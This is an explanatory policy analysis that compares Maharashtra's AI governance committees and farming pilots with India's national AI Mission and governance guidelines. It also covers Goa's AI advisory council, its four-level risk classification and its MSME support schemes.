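The farming policy allowed three months to form the committees and open the Innovation Centre, nine months to reach the pilot stage and twelve to reach state-wide expansion, all from an unspecified starting date. That leaves only three months between the pilots and the expansion, less time than a cotton crop takes to grow, so a product could reach the whole state before anyone had tested it through a full season.

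The steering committee is to review projects every two years, which is slow for a technology that changes in months. But the Innovation Centre is supposed to track projects continuously on dashboards, so officials could find problems between reviews. The state will also review the whole policy after three years and study whether the results justified the cost.

Those reviews matter more than the design as evidence of whether such committees work. A good test would be how many pilots the steering committee stopped. If it stopped none, either every product worked or the stages were a formality. The policy also provides for an annual public report on AI in agriculture, which could show how many farmers were still using a product after the subsidy ended. The AI committees could apply both measures to their own projects.

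### The national mission and the governance guidelines

The IndiaAI Mission, the model for Maharashtra's AI policy, aims to increase its GPUs from 38,000 to 100,000, according to PIB. In February, its AIKosh platform had more than 9,500 datasets and 273 AI models, and its training programmes were supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates.

These figures measure how much the Mission provides, but not how much people benefit from it. The 20 government systems in use by August are better evidence of benefit, though the number is much smaller. Maharashtra's committees will also be tempted to count GPUs and approvals, because these are easier to count than working systems.

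The governance guidelines deal with a different problem, how to limit the harm from AI without slowing its spread. The national IT ministry appointed a committee to draft them in July 2025, and the committee recommended roles for three bodies:

- **AI Governance Group:** It would coordinate AI policy across the national government and keep it in line with national priorities.
- **Technology and Policy Expert Committee:** It would advise the group on matters of national and international importance.
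- **AI Safety Institute:** It would do research, draft standards, develop tests and advise regulators and industry.

In February the first two had not yet been formed, and the guidelines listed forming them as a short-term task. It was less clear whether the institute existed. PIB's explainer lists it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommend, but the detailed recommendation is only to give it adequate resources, which suggests that it did.

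Like Maharashtra's Technical Committee, the expert committee advises a more powerful body. But it advises on policy, whereas the Technical Committee examines individual proposals for public money. None of the three national bodies has a stated role in approving subsidies, so their members would have less reason to favour a project for the jobs it promised.

The guidelines rely mostly on existing laws and on bodies that already supervise particular fields, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking, rather than creating a single AI regulator. The drafting committee preferred innovation to caution when other things were equal, and encouraged voluntary safeguards. It acknowledged that voluntary rules lack legal force and that people often have no easy way to complain.

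A state may therefore wait a long time for national bodies to check its AI systems. The AI Safety Institute could still help if it publishes tests for accuracy or bias, because Maharashtra's Technical Committee could require applicants to pass them and would not have to invent its own. The guidelines also call for a national database of AI incidents. Maharashtra's departments could use it to report errors such as wrongly rejected patients or false police matches, and to learn from other states' mistakes.

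### Goa's council

Goa's IT department announced its draft policy on 30 April, the day after Maharashtra's cabinet approved its own. The public could read Goa's draft from 4 May, according to the Government of Goa's *Public Notice* (2026). The draft provides for a Goa AI Advisory Council, chaired by the chief minister or a nominated minister, with the IT minister as vice-chair.

The council would have 23 members if each listed department sent one secretary. Ten would come from outside the state administration:

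- the heads of Goa University and two national technical institutes
- three representatives of industry associations
- two representatives of start-ups
- two further members, including at least one woman and one person from a marginalised community

Health and agriculture also have seats, unlike in the reported membership of Maharashtra's Steering Committee.

A chief minister can settle a dispute between departments immediately, whereas Maharashtra's chief secretary may have to refer it to ministers. But chief ministers are busy, and a large council that depends on one may postpone its quarterly meetings. Ministers could also press the council to help a favoured company. The council's listed powers reduce that danger somewhat, because they cover budgets, progress, guidelines and policy advice but not individual applications.

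Goa's council can approve budgets, despite the word "advisory" in its name, but its approval is not enough to release money. The finance department would issue separate orders on the policy's funding, and every scheme, grant and incentive would need approval under the state's financial rules. Maharashtra may have a similar requirement in its general rules, but no report on the October resolution mentions one.

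Under Goa's draft, the council also gets the results of an annual index of each department's readiness for AI, to help it decide where to spend money. If Maharashtra used its yearly readiness audit the same way, the Steering Committee could direct money to departments with useful data and trained staff. Departments without these might then fall further behind, so some of the money would have to help them catch up.

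The Government of Goa chose a non-profit company called Goa AI Mission to handle daily work. It would run an AI laboratory, organise events and manage international partnerships, while the IT department would remain responsible for the policy. This gives Maharashtra a second model for its own Mission. A company can usually hire specialists more easily than a government department, but the secretary can more easily control an office inside the department, like the Innovation Centre.

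### Goa's rules on risk

Goa's draft differs most from Maharashtra's design in its treatment of risk. Departments would have to put every AI system they buy, build or use into one of four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The government will not buy or use it | Social scoring of citizens |
| High risk | It strongly influences decisions about people's rights, benefits, health or safety | Deciding who qualifies for a subsidy |
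| Medium risk | It improves operations but could affect safety or rights | Managing tourist crowds |
| Low risk | It helps with internal work and does not directly affect citizens | Office productivity tools |

A department could not start using a high-risk system until it had an approved impact assessment and a plan for human oversight. It would also have to give the IT department documents on the model and its data, and meet a state standard for cybersecurity and record-keeping.

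The hospital that wants to check patients' faces would be subject to these rules in Goa, but no committee in Maharashtra has a reported duty to impose them. The system would almost certainly count as high risk, because a wrong result could delay treatment, so the hospital would have to complete the assessment before switching on the cameras. Goa's draft also calls for separate error figures for different groups and human review of any decision that goes against a citizen.

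Goa planned to enforce these rules through its purchasing. The state's procurement company would put them into every tender, and a supplier that broke them could lose its contract, its payment or its right to bid again. Maharashtra could do much the same through a GR.

The draft leaves it largely unclear who would run the system. It assigns risk classification to a Goa AI Authority, but the chapter on institutions includes no such body, so its chair and members are unknown. The draft also doesn't name the official who would approve an impact assessment. A passage about Goa's own purchasing refers to compliance with "the GDPR and AI Act", which are European Union laws. If Maharashtra borrowed the draft's detailed rules, it would need to name a person or body to apply them.

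### What changed before Goa launched its policy

Goa launched its policy on 22 October, six days before Maharashtra set up its committees. The draft had left most of the amounts open, but Business Standard reports that the launched version provides about ₹250 crore over three years, with ₹50 crore in the first. Most of the spending will therefore come in the second and third years, after the new bodies have had time to start work.

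The help for small firms may also have changed. The draft offered 200 MSMEs a year a free workshop to find a suitable use for AI. A firm with an approved plan could then receive a subsidy of 25 per cent, up to ₹10 lakh. It would have to report after six and twelve months, and the state could recover part of the money if the firm had no good reason for not using the AI system.

Business Standard reports that Goa's policy, as launched, will support up to 600 MSMEs, which matches 200 a year for three years. The article mentions free assessments, subsidised advice and mentoring, but not the 25 per cent subsidy. Goa may have dropped the subsidy, or the newspaper may have left it out. At the maximum rate, the subsidy would have cost ₹60 crore, nearly a quarter of the budget.

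The launched policy has a higher training target for women than the draft did. The draft's target was for women and young people to make up at least 20 per cent of the 50,000 people who would receive AI certificates by 2030. The launched policy's target is for at least 25 per cent to be women and 30 per cent to be under 30.

Business Standard did not cover the council or the risk levels, so it is unclear whether either remains as drafted. The draft's impact assessments were due to begin by September 2026, before the launch, so that date must have been missed or revised.

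Maharashtra plans to help more than eight times as many MSMEs as Goa, so it would have more trouble checking each one. It could still use the draft's idea of diagnosing each business's needs before any payment. If a manufacturer learned that it needed better record-keeping rather than AI, both it and the state would save money.
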